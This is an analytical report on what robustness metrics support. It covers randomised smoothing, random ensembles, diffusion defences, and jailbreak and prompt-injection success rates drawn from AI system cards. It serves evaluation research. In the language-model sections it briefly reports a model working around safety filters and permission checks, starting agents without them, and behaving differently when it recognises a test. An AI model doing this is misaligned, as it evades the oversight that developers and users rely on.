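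A q-norm could support a reliability claim indirectly. An error always has a cross-entropy loss of at least ln 2, because the correct label then has at most half of the probability. It follows from Markov's inequality that

Pr[ error ] ≤ ( ‖L‖_q / ln 2 )^q.

If the norm for a photograph is 0.5 at q = 100, fewer than one random change in 10^14 causes an error. But the claim needs an upper bound on the norm for that photograph, and Rice and colleagues' method gives only an estimate.

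AT-PR is useful mainly as a training method. Finding an all-error region proves that one of that size exists, but the search starts from errors that PGD finds, so it cannot rule out a wider one.

### An attacker with a limited search budget

Raman and colleagues describe a "lazy adversary" who draws one random change and submits it. This attacker succeeds with probability 1 − PR. Now suppose the attacker can draw B random changes and submit the worst. If p is the probability that one change causes an error, then

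chance of success = 1 − (1 − p)^B ≤ min( Bp, 1 ).

The right-hand side is the graded penalty with ρ = 1/B. CVaR is therefore an upper bound on both the average loss and the expected loss an attacker can achieve by taking the worst of B random draws. In our list, the worst of five random draws has an expected loss of 2.22, and CVaR at ρ = 1/5 is 2.6.

CVaR describes a limited search budget only for an attacker who searches at random. If p is one in a million, 3,073 random draws succeed about 0.3% of the time. With the same number of queries, the attacker in the earlier flat-boundary example succeeds every time. CVaR at ρ = 1/3,073 would greatly understate the risk from that attacker.

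Other measures correspond to attackers with different limits. Wang, Zhang and colleagues measure PR under the most harmful noise distribution they can find. When the noise does not depend on the image, this measure corresponds to an attacker who can study the classifier but must choose a noise generator before seeing the image, and who gets one draw. AT-PR's radius k suits an attacker with limited precision, such as someone whose printed sticker never appears on camera exactly as intended, because a wider all-error region lets the attack tolerate more inaccuracy.

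None of these measures counts the steps of a guided search. To describe an attacker limited to B queries, an evaluator has to specify an attack and report the share of inputs on which it succeeds within B queries. That figure is easy to interpret, but a more efficient attack could succeed on more inputs within the same limit.

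## What can be claimed about a classifier whose output is partly random?

The classifiers discussed so far always give the same image the same label. Some defences make the label partly random, either by adding noise to each image before classifying it or by picking one of several networks at random. An altered photograph that causes an error on one attempt may therefore get the correct label on the next.

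Randomness can enter a robustness claim in three places:

- **The input.** Rain or camera noise changes the photograph, but the classifier is fixed. Probabilistic robustness (PR) describes this case.
- **The model.** The classifier draws random numbers each time it runs, so even an unchanged photograph can get different labels.
- **The test.** The evaluator estimates a quantity from a sample, and the sample may be unlucky.

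Percentages in PROVEN and randomised smoothing measure different things. In PROVEN, by Weng and colleagues, 99.99% is the share of input noise that the guarantee covers. A 99.9% certificate from randomised smoothing has a 0.1% chance of being wrong because its statistical test can err, but a correct certificate covers every change to the input up to a stated size.

### How randomised smoothing works

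Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, start with any base classifier f and define a smoothed classifier g:

g(x) = the label that f returns most often for x + ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let p be the probability that f gives a noisy copy the winning label. If p is above one half, g returns the same label for every change with a Euclidean length below

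R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

If σ is 0.5 and f gives 99% of noisy copies of a photograph the label "stop", then R is 0.5 × 2.33 = 1.16.

This is the flat-boundary formula from earlier, with 1 − p as the error rate. For an ordinary network it only indicated roughly how far away the nearest error was. For g it is a guarantee, because g takes a vote over noisy copies. If an attacker changes the image by δ, many of the new noisy copies could also have come from the original image, so f cannot suddenly mislabel most of them. Cohen and colleagues worked out which base classifier would lose the most votes. It has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, and its share of votes for the original label falls to

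Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

Suppose a base classifier f returns a class with probability p > 1/2 when Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ is added to the input. If the input is then shifted by δ, the probability that f returns that class under the same noise stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p), even for the worst-case f with that p. The proof assumes nothing about the structure of f, so it applies to networks too large for other verifiers. Cohen and colleagues also prove that p alone is not enough to certify a larger radius.

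The claim is worst-case despite the noise, because it makes no assumption about how the attacker chooses δ. Zhao therefore treats smoothing as a way to certify a safe radius, not as a measure of PR.

The radius is a Euclidean length, so it can seem large even when it allows only a small change to every value in an image. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 0.021 moves the image a distance of 1.16. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that radius allows every value to change by only 0.0013, about a third of one brightness level.

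A larger σ allows larger radii but makes the images harder to classify. On ImageNet, the smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% with a σ of 0.25, 57% with 0.5 and 44% with 1.0.

### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and take the most common label as a guess.
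2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. Calculate a lower confidence limit for p, with a chance α = 0.001 of being too high.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise abstain.

Even if all n copies agree, the lower limit for p is only α^(1/n). With 100,000 copies, this limit is 0.99993, so the radius can be at most 3.81σ, or 1.91 when σ is 0.5. One table by Cohen and colleagues lists a certified accuracy of 19% at a radius of 2.0 with a σ of 0.5. That radius is above the maximum, so the σ in that row is probably a misprint.

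Raising the cap quickly becomes expensive:

| Radius to certify | Copies needed if all agree, α = 0.001 |
|---|---|
| 3σ | 5,100 |
| 4σ | 218,000 |
| 5σ | 24 million |
| 6σ | 7 billion |

CERTIFY took 15 seconds per CIFAR-10 image with 100,000 copies, so certifying a radius of 5σ would take about an hour per image. Cohen and colleagues did not use multi-level splitting because it appeared to lack a formal guarantee at a stated confidence.

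The value of α applies to each certificate separately. If a developer certifies all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images at α = 0.001, about ten certificates may be false, and nobody can tell which. Ten images are only 0.1% of the total, so this hardly matters for a claim about the share of images certified, but it does matter for a claim that every certificate is correct. Lowering α to 10^−7 would keep the chance of even one false certificate below 0.1%, and would reduce the cap only from 3.81σ to 3.60σ. A developer must also not rerun CERTIFY and keep the best result, because choosing the largest radius from ten runs raises the chance of a false certificate to as much as 1%.

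### The classifier that is actually deployed

The certificate describes g, an ideal classifier that returns the most common label across infinitely many noisy copies of the input. A deployed system can only use a finite sample. Cohen and colleagues' procedure, PREDICT, classifies n noisy copies and compares the counts of the two most common labels. It abstains if the difference is not statistically significant. The chance that it returns a label other than g's is at most α.

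With σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, PREDICT abstained on 12% of ImageNet images when n was 100, 4% when n was 1,000 and 1% when n was 10,000. An attacker can make abstentions far more common. The photograph with p = 0.99 has a certified radius of 1.16, and a change of length 1.0, which is within that radius, can reduce the vote for "stop" to 63%. With 100 copies and only two labels in contention, PREDICT would then abstain about 78% of the time. With 1,000 copies it would almost always answer. A certificate therefore doesn't guarantee that the system will recognise the sign, and a car that gets no answer needs a safe way to proceed.

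The two error rates also behave differently over repeated queries. The certificate is either true or false once the tester issues it, whereas PREDICT draws new noise for every query. If each query has a 0.1% chance of returning the wrong label, an attacker who submits the same image 1,000 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong label, even if the certificate is true.

A developer could use the same noise every time, so that an attacker gains nothing by resubmitting an image. But this creates a new deterministic classifier that Cohen and colleagues' theorem doesn't cover, and an attacker who learns the noise can look for a change to the image that defeats the classifier with that particular noise. *Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) argues that critical decisions need a fixed label for each input. It proves that a classifier with enough random draws fixed in advance performs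 almost as well under attack as the random original. The number of draws has to grow with the logarithm of the number of possible attacks. For changes of up to 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 image file, that logarithm is about 8,700, so a few fixed draws are not enough.

### When rounding breaks the proof

*Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2022) shows that the theorem can fail on a real computer. The proof requires the noisy copies of two similar images to overlap, but computers round numbers, so adding noise to a given pixel value can produce only certain results. A base classifier could therefore identify the original image from the last digits of a noisy copy.

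In the simplest example, a classifier labels a single brightness value x by checking whether (x − a) + a equals x, where a is 210/255. In exact arithmetic the two are always equal, but on a computer rounding often makes them differ. Smoothing with a σ of 0.5 certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, yet the smoothed classifier gives a different label to a brightness of 0, which is 0.82 away.

Voráček and Hein extended the trick to images. They built a classifier that smoothing certifies at a radius of 3 on all 1,000 of their test images, although each image has an adversarial example within a distance of 1. A dishonest company could combine this classifier with a normal network and pass a certification test on a known set of images. Smoothing also assumes that the base classifier's output does not depend on earlier queries. A classifier that gives one answer for its first million calls and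 another afterwards would get false certificates.

They found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary networks they tested, so the flaw isn't a reason to dismiss published results. But their corrected procedure adds almost no overhead for images, so there is little reason not to use it in an assurance case.

### One attempt or a hundred

Most random defences come without a certificate. To describe how well they resist attacks, let s be the probability that the classifier mislabels a particular altered photograph when it draws its random numbers afresh. The attack's success can then mean any of the following:

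- **Success per draw:** s, the chance that a single attempt works.
- **Success within k draws:** 1 − (1 − s)^k, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts works.
- **Success on every draw:** s = 1, so the attack works whatever the random numbers are.

For a fixed classifier, s is either 0 or 1, and these measures agree. For a random one they can differ enormously, and the average success per draw does not determine the others. Here are three invented systems with the same average:

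| How success is spread over photographs | One attempt | 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of photographs fail on every draw, the rest never | 1% | 1% |
| 10% of photographs fail on a tenth of draws, the rest never | 1% | 10% |
| Every photograph fails on 1% of draws | 1% | 63% |

These three systems are the two extremes and one case in between. If a tester knows only that the average is 1%, the risk after 100 attempts could be anywhere from 1% to 63%. A test that attacks each photograph once cannot narrow this range, however many photographs it includes. Attacking each photograph twice helps a lot, because among 10,000 photographs, both attempts would succeed on about 100 in the first system, ten in the second and one in the third.

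In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "Nag Factor" for the advantage an attacker gains by repeating a query. If a classifier labels an image correctly with probability p on each query, it does so N times in a row with probability p^N. They compared randomised smoothing on CIFAR-10 with a version that reuses the same noise for every query. The attacker resubmitted the same image and needed only one error. The random version's accuracy fell as the number of attempts grew, even when each prediction was a vote over 100 noisy copies, while the fixed version's accuracy stayed level.

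The argument holds on average over images but not for each image. If the developer fixes the noise, a photograph that gets the wrong label on 1% of draws has a 1% chance of getting it permanently. Fixing the noise turns the bottom row of the table into something like the top row, provided the attacker cannot search for changes that exploit the fixed noise. Storing the answer for each image is less effective, because an attacker can alter one pixel slightly and get a fresh draw.

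### Random ensembles

A random ensemble answers each query with one of several networks, chosen at random. In *Randomization matters*, Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020) argue for this kind of randomness. They model attack and defence as a game in which the attacker incurs a small penalty for changing inputs, and prove that for any deterministic classifier, some random mixture of classifiers has a lower average risk under attack.

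That average is success per draw. One of their own examples shows how much this matters. An attacker can cause an error on eight points with the original classifier, and on seven after adversarial training. With a random mixture, two points fail on every draw and nine fail on half of draws, an average of 6.5. Pinot and colleagues stop there, but we can calculate what happens if the attacker tries again:

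| Classifier | One attempt | Two attempts | Ten attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Adversarially trained | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Random mixture | 6.5 | 8.75 | 10.99 |

The mixture is the best of the three against one attempt and the worst against two.

Pinot and colleagues also trained a mixture of two networks on CIFAR-10. The mixture was 55% accurate under a PGD attack adapted to it, compared with 42% for a single adversarially trained network. They acknowledged that their method gives no certificate.

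The improvement disappeared under a stronger attack. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) explain in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* that the adapted PGD attack increases the networks' average loss. It may therefore follow a compromise direction that fools neither of two networks, even when another change to the input would fool one of them. Their own attack, ARC, takes the networks one at a time and keeps a change only if it does not raise the ensemble's average accuracy. For one pair of small networks, robust accuracy was 61.10% under the adapted PGD attack and 40.71% under ARC, compared with 45.66% for a single adversarially trained network.

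Random restarts did not reveal the problem. With ten restarts, robust accuracy was 62.95%, slightly higher than without them, because the attack kept the change with the highest average loss instead of the one that fooled the most networks. A test can therefore appear to have converged even though its attack is optimizing the wrong quantity.

In later work, Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, determined when a two-network ensemble helps. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of inputs on which an attacker can fool each network. Let D be the share on which the attacker can fool either network but no single change fools both. Choosing between the networks with equal probability gives an average risk per draw of

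(η₁ + η₂ − D)/2.

This is lower than the risk of the better network only if D is greater than the difference between η₁ and η₂. Adversarial examples often work on several networks, which keeps D small in practice.

Even the best case offers little protection against repeated attempts. If an attacker can fool each network on the same half of all inputs, but never both with one change, the ensemble halves the risk per draw from 50% to 25%. After ten attempts with the same altered image, the risk is back up to 49.95%. Dbouk and Shanbhag's newer training method roughly matches the robustness of existing methods with less computation per query.

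### Random preprocessing

Other defences alter the image at random before classifying it. *Mitigating Adversarial Effects Through Randomization* (2017) resized each image by a random amount and padded it at a random position. One attack reduced an undefended ImageNet network's accuracy to 0%, but with the random layers in front, accuracy under the same attack was 98.3%. But the attacker had targeted the network without those layers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) bypassed the defence with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the attack's gradient over many random draws. The 2017 paper had dismissed an attack over a larger set of random patterns as computationally impossible.

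More recent defences use diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. The best known, DiffPure, adds noise to the input and has a diffusion model remove it before classification. Estimates of its robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, for changes of up to 8/255, have fallen steadily:

| Evaluation | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper, approximate gradients | 70.64% |
| Two later evaluations, stronger attacks | 46.84% and 45.83% |
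| Exact gradients, one draw per prediction | 45.69% |
| Exact gradients, average of 50 draws | 42.75% |
| Noise fixed and known to the attacker | 16.8% |

The two rows with exact gradients come from Du, Hill and Cai (2026), *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. Earlier evaluators often approximated the gradient because calculating it through a long series of cleaning steps took too much memory. Du and colleagues store the intermediate images and recompute each step when they need it.

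Averaging 50 draws raised accuracy on unchanged images from 89.00% to 93.33% but lowered it under attack. Both can happen because averaging, like voting, makes likely outcomes nearly certain, whether they are right or wrong. If an altered image causes an error on 60% of draws, a single draw is still correct 40% of the time, but a vote over 50 draws is almost always wrong.

Du and colleagues warn against recording a success the first time a random classifier errs during an attack. One error confirms an adversarial example if the classifier is fixed, but a random classifier may err by chance. If it mislabels an image on 1% of draws, at least one error will occur in 63% of 100-step attacks, even if the attack has no effect. The evaluator would then be reporting the chance of at least one error in 100 draws as the chance of an error on each draw. Du and colleagues instead save the altered image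 and test it again with new noise.

Researchers disagree about what the 16.8% means. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024), which introduced the test with known noise, concludes that these defences use randomness to evade effective attacks and do not really remove harmful changes. Yuezhang and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, similarly count robustness as genuine only if it remains under fixed noise, and attribute the rest to gradient masking that EOT cannot remove. They found that DiffPure-style cleaning moves images further from the originals. In one test, the average distance rose from 1.08 to 3.64, and the random noise affected the result about 170 times as much as the attacker's change did.

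This seems too strict for a system whose noise the attacker cannot predict. A change then has to work across many draws of the noise, which gives the system real protection as well as making the attacker's search harder. In theory, knowing the noise can only help an attacker, so true accuracy per draw is at least as high as true accuracy with known noise. But 16.8% is only an upper limit on true accuracy with known noise, so it gives no minimum for accuracy per draw.

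Lucas and colleagues had reached a more favourable view of DiffPure's cleaning step. In their test, robust accuracy was 88% with fresh noise, 83% when the system alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single pattern. They inferred that most of the robustness did not depend on randomness. The later results suggest that their attack missed many errors. Larger pixel changes are also a threat. *TARO* (2026) reports that an attack using smooth, large-scale patterns, with no limit on how much each pixel changes, reduced the accuracy of two standard diffusion defences to 0.0%.

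### Matching the evidence to the claim

A claim about a random classifier has to state whether the system draws new random numbers for each query, whether the attacker can predict them, and how many attempts the attacker gets. The evidence then supports the following:

| Evidence | Claim it supports |
|---|---|
| Random changes to the input of a fixed classifier | Changes from the stated distribution cause errors at no more than the estimated rate, within sampling error |
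| A smoothing certificate | With confidence 1 − α, no change shorter than R alters the ideal classifier's label |
| The same certificate, with PREDICT in use | If the certificate is true, each query within R returns a wrong label with probability at most α, though the system may abstain |
| An attack that averages over draws, retested with new noise | Accuracy on one attempt is at most the measured figure |
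| The same altered images, each submitted k times | The share of images that survive k attempts is at most the measured figure |
| An attack on known noise | Accuracy is at most the measured figure if the attacker can predict the noise |

The attack results also carry sampling error, and none of them gives a minimum level of security.

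## What do attack success rates establish about language models?

A language model takes a text, called a prompt, and samples its reply piece by piece, so it can respond differently to the same input, like the random classifiers in the previous section. Evaluators usually report its robustness as an attack success rate. Most published rates concern two kinds of attack. In a jailbreak, the user tries to get the model to do something its developer forbids. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides an instruction in an email, web page or file that the model reads while working for someone else.

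The earlier definitions of robustness do not apply directly to language models. The attacker may send any text, so no radius separates permitted changes from forbidden ones. There is often no correct label either, so a judge, either a person or another model, has to decide whether a reply means the attack succeeded.

Sampling also changes the meaning of the worst case. Let

p(x) = Pr[ the reply to prompt x shows the forbidden behaviour ].

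*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the elicitation probability and finds that it is small but not zero for many prompts, including some that the model refuses almost every time. Asking whether a bad reply is possible at all is therefore uninformative. The average of p(x) over a distribution of prompts corresponds to 1 − PR. The maximum of p(x) over all possible texts corresponds to the worst case, but nobody can search all those texts to find it.

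### Attempts, targets and k

A target is one thing the attacker wants, such as an answer to a particular forbidden request. Suppose an evaluator makes K attempts on each of N targets, and let aᵢⱼ be 1 if attempt j on target i succeeds and 0 if it fails. Then

success per attempt = (1/NK) Σᵢ Σⱼ aᵢⱼ

success within k attempts = (1/N) Σᵢ max(aᵢ₁, …, aᵢₖ)

success per target = success within all K attempts.

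A per-target rate is therefore incomplete without K. As with random classifiers, the per-attempt average does not determine the other two.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how far attack success rates can differ depending on whether they are measured per attempt or per scenario. The security firm Gray Swan ran an automated prompt-injection attacker 200 times on each of 40 coding scenarios. Probes are an extra safeguard that looks for injected instructions.

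| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with a success | With probes: attempts | With probes: scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Without probes, Fable 5.1 is 3.5 times as vulnerable as Opus 5 per attempt, but only 1.15 times as vulnerable per scenario. The roughly 741 successful attacks on Fable 5.1 could have come from as few as four scenarios or from all 40, so a reader could not tell from the 9.26% per-attempt success rate alone that attacks succeeded in 31 scenarios.

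The 8,000 attempts also make the test look more precise than it is. If the 40 scenarios were a random sample of coding tasks, the 95% confidence interval for the per-scenario rate would be about 62% to 89%, and more attempts on the same scenarios would not narrow it.

Tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, show a similar pattern. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time. If every target had been equally vulnerable and the attempts independent, attacks would have succeeded against practically all the targets within 200 attempts. About a fifth of the targets must therefore be much harder to attack than the average suggests.

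### What developers publish

Developers report these tests in system cards, the documents they release with new models. The OpenAI figures in the next table are for GPT-5.6 Sol, date from August 2026, and come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The others come from Anthropic's September card, where Mythos 5.1 is the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards.

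| Test | Attempts | Does the attacker adapt? | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, Fable 5.1 | 1, 10 and 15 | no, fixed set of attacks | 0.1%, 0.7% and 1.0% |
| Same test, Opus 5 | 1, 10 and 15 | no | 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8% |
| Same test, Gemini 3.7 Flash | 15 | no | 9.2% |
| Prompt injection in coding, Fable 5.1 | 200 per scenario | trained on these scenarios against earlier Claude models | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios |
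| Direct injection by the user, GPT-5.6 Sol | rate per attempt | automated attacker trained by OpenAI | about 0.05% |
| Injection through content the model reads, GPT-5.6 Sol | rate per attempt | automated attacker | 3.77% |
| Harmful requests, Mythos 5.1 | 1 | no | 5.33% |
| Malicious coding requests, Mythos 5.1 | 10 for each of 61 requests | no | 9.7% of attempts |

The last row leaves a wide range of possibilities. A rate of 9.7% means that about 59 of 610 attempts succeeded. All 59 could belong to six requests that the model nearly always accepts, or they could be spread over 59 requests that it accepts one time in ten. Someone who can try each request ten times would succeed on 10% of requests in the first case and 97% in the second.

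The rate in the top row, 0.07%, is based on only five successful attacks, which Anthropic counted in 7,124 runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be roughly 0.02% to 0.16%. In 23% of the runs, a safety filter rerouted the task to an older model, Opus 4.8, so the rate describes the whole product rather than one model. This makes it more relevant to users, who get the same product, but less useful for comparing models.

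Safeguards matter as much for misuse. On the same kind of harmful requests, the failure rate fell from 5.33% to 0.47% when the model ran with the instructions Anthropic uses in its consumer app.

Google has published less comparable information. According to VentureBeat, the launch materials for Gemini 3 described stronger resistance to prompt injection but gave no number. *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* explains Google's method, which measures how often optimised attacks succeed across many conversation histories. It correctly notes that weak attacks reveal little about how vulnerable a system is.

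### Rates that cannot be compared

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that many published comparisons of attack success rates do not support the conclusions drawn from them. They say that to compare two rates, we need to know that both estimate the same kind of quantity. Whether they do depends on the distribution of the attacker's goals, the definition of success, and the conditions of the attack, including the number of attempts.

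Their main example is a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own jailbreak method and 31% for a rival, both on Llama 2, an open model from 2023. The paper sampled 392 replies to each request with its own method and counted a success if the best one passed, but sampled only one reply with the rival. If each reply has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The 58-point gap could therefore come entirely from the difference in the number of attempts.

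Chouldechova and colleagues also tested the earlier paper's conclusion that the sampling settings mattered. Under most settings, the success rate per attempt stayed near 20%. But the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose as the settings made replies more varied, because more requests went from practically no chance of success to a small one.

They then checked a large comparison of jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues against the simplest baseline, which was to ask the unmodified question 50 times. This succeeded on 83% of requests. The best method in the comparison had reached 88%, also with about 50 attempts, and most of the others had stayed below 60%. The two experiments used different judges, so the five-point difference means little, but if a method doesn't beat plain repetition, its success rate doesn't show that it adds anything.

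An attack success rate can also be meaningless if the requests counted as harmful are not. Chu and colleagues' 160 "harmful" requests include one for tips on using adult dating apps. For requests about political activities, they reported a success rate above 80% on two OpenAI models, despite OpenAI's ban on such use. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in that category and found that one clearly violated the policy, seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed, so answering those two is correct behavior.

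Attack success rates for the same model can change between reports. On Gray Swan's test, The Decoder gives rates within 15 attempts of 2.8% for Fable 5 and 2.0% for Opus 5, while the September card gives 6.5% and 4.8%. Between the two reports, Gray Swan added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and Anthropic changed which safeguards were active. On the adaptive coding test, Fable 5's rate is 0.41% in Digital Applied (2026), an agency's summary of the June card, and 9.70% in the September card. This 24-fold difference is far more likely to reflect a change in the test than in the model, so a trend line through successive cards would be misleading.

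### When the judge is wrong

An image classifier's error is easy to confirm because the correct label is known. A language model's failure depends on a judge, and judges make mistakes. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of harmless replies that it wrongly counts as successes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that, on average,

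measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

In their example, two systems both have a true rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of replies from each. The measured rates are nevertheless 46% and 60%. We can work backwards to the error rates that produce this:

| | TPR | FPR | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| System A | 76% | 16% | 46% |
| System B | 90% | 30% | 60% |

A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to validate a comparison. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting its errors separately for each model and each attack method. If we know them, we can correct the rate:

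α = (measured rate − FPR)/(TPR − FPR).

False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If 0.1% of attempts succeed, and the judge detects 90% of successes but also flags 1% of failures as successes, the measured success rate is 1.09%, about 11 times too high. Repeated attempts make this worse. If the judge's errors are independent, an attack that never works would still appear to succeed on 87% of targets within 200 attempts. Evaluators therefore have to verify an apparent success before counting the target as broken.

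Some tests avoid the problem by checking the outcome directly. In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, software checks whether the attacker achieved a concrete goal within 400 calls to the model. No such check exists for whether a paragraph of advice is dangerous. Anthropic deliberately grades its harmful-request test strictly, and many of the replies it marked as failures discouraged the harmful act but included some procedural detail. Part of the 5.33% therefore reflects how strictly Anthropic chose to grade.

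People can read the same outputs and disagree about whether an attack succeeded. SecurityWeek describes a dispute over apparent jailbreaks of Fable 5 that an outside researcher shared. Anthropic concluded that some of the outputs came from elsewhere and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see in testing

A developer may test a few thousand prompts before a model receives billions. Jones and colleagues try to bridge this gap by extrapolating from the most dangerous prompts in a small test. Their method has four steps:

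1. Draw m prompts from the distribution expected in use, and estimate p(x) for each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit the line log S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of prompts with a score above ψ.
4. Extend the line to the score that only one prompt in n exceeds, ψ = −(log n + b)/a, and convert it back into a probability.

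The published version of the last formula has the sign of b reversed. The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which CLEVER also used, under the assumption that the highest scores behave like the tail of a Gumbel distribution.

Suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of about 10^−6, and the most dangerous in 1,000 about 10^−4. The exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. Under the method's assumption, it shrinks by a third of its current value with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is 0.2% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 1.7% for the worst in 100,000. A test of 1,000 prompts with one reply each would probably show no failures.

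The same fit gives three forecasts. Worst-query risk is the largest p(x) among n prompts. Behaviour frequency is the share of prompts with p(x) above a threshold such as 0.5. Aggregate risk is the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts gets one reply:

aggregate risk = 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ)).

Aggregate risk can be high even if no single prompt is dangerous, because small chances add up over many prompts.

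Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models from 2024, using 100,000 generated prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They fitted the line using 100 to 1,000 prompts and compared the forecasts with results for 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. Their baseline was a simpler method that fits a normal curve to all the scores.

| Forecast | Average error, tail method | Average error, baseline |
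|---|---|---|
| Worst-query risk | 1.7 orders of magnitude | 2.4 |
| Behaviour frequency | 0.76 to 0.84 | 3.31 to 4.04 |
| Aggregate risk, from 1,000 prompts | 1.3 | 2.5 |

An error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of 50, yet 72% of the forecasts of worst-query risk were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% missed by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. The method did better when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000, with 86% of misuse forecasts within a factor of ten. Its forecasts were too low, and so falsely reassuring, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline.

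Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would produce one specified sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other wordings of the same information. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 prompts. Its predictions of whether the worst prompt would succeed on more than half of its replies were correct 75% of the time.

Jones and colleagues compared their forecasts with larger samples, so the forecasts have better support than RoMA's fitted curve had. They are still estimates and not bounds because, as with RoMA, a small sample can miss a rare and unusually dangerous kind of input. Extrapolating from 1,000 prompts to a billion would also span six orders of magnitude, while the experiments covered at most three.

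### Ordinary users and determined attackers

A reliability figure for ordinary users has to be based on what they actually do, and few of the published rates are. One exception comes from Anthropic's internal monitoring, which found Mythos 5.1 working around safety filters or permission checks, or starting other agents without them, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. This failure rate reflects a real operational profile, but the users were Anthropic's own staff, and the rate includes only the cases that monitoring detected.

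Attack success rates need another factor before they describe a user's risk:

chance of a successful injection per task = share of tasks that contain an injection × success rate per injection.

If one task in 10,000 contained an injected instruction and 0.1% of those instructions worked, one task in ten million would go wrong. The one-in-10,000 figure is hypothetical, and system cards do not measure the real rate. TechRepublic therefore warns that OpenAI's percentages are not the probability of a breach in use. The share of tasks containing injected instructions would also rise if attackers found the attacks worthwhile.

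Jones and colleagues' forecasts suit situations where many people misuse a model without studying it. Their method assumes that prompts in deployment follow the same distribution as test prompts, and they acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

For a determined attacker, the relevant measure is how often an attacker who adapts succeeds within k attempts, where k is the number of attempts the attacker can make. In Fable 5.1's coding results, fixed attacks succeeded on 0.3% of targets within 15 attempts, while the trained attacker succeeded on 78% of scenarios within 200. The scenarios differ as well as the attackers, so we cannot attribute the whole gap to adaptation, but the 0.3% would be a poor basis for a security claim. Anthropic cautions that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

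Anthropic also considers the 200-attempt test generous to the attacker, since real attackers rarely know the exact deployment and risk detection with every try. This is a fair reason to expect most attackers to succeed less often. But Gray Swan trained its attacker on earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on Fable 5.1, so an attacker trained against Fable 5.1 might do better. The 78% is at best a lower limit on what such an attacker could achieve on those scenarios.

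Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found signs in 43% of its behavioural audit transcripts that Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this influence a choice. These audits are separate from the attack tests. According to cheema, Anthropic barely estimates the direction or size of the effect. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) likewise cautions that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish reliability across settings.

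## Can a rating of attack difficulty replace a probability of attack?

An attack success rate measures how often an attack works when someone tries it. To calculate a risk, we also need to know how often someone will try, and no laboratory test can measure that. Engineers in several industries therefore rate how difficult an attack is and use the rating in place of a probability. This helps them decide which weaknesses to fix first, but the rating is not a probability of attack and can change completely while the system stays the same.

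### Why risk formulas ask for a likelihood

Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues (2023), in *Risk Assessment Graphs*, note that engineers usually determine risk from the probability of an event and its impact. For attacks on a stop-sign classifier, we can write

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success.

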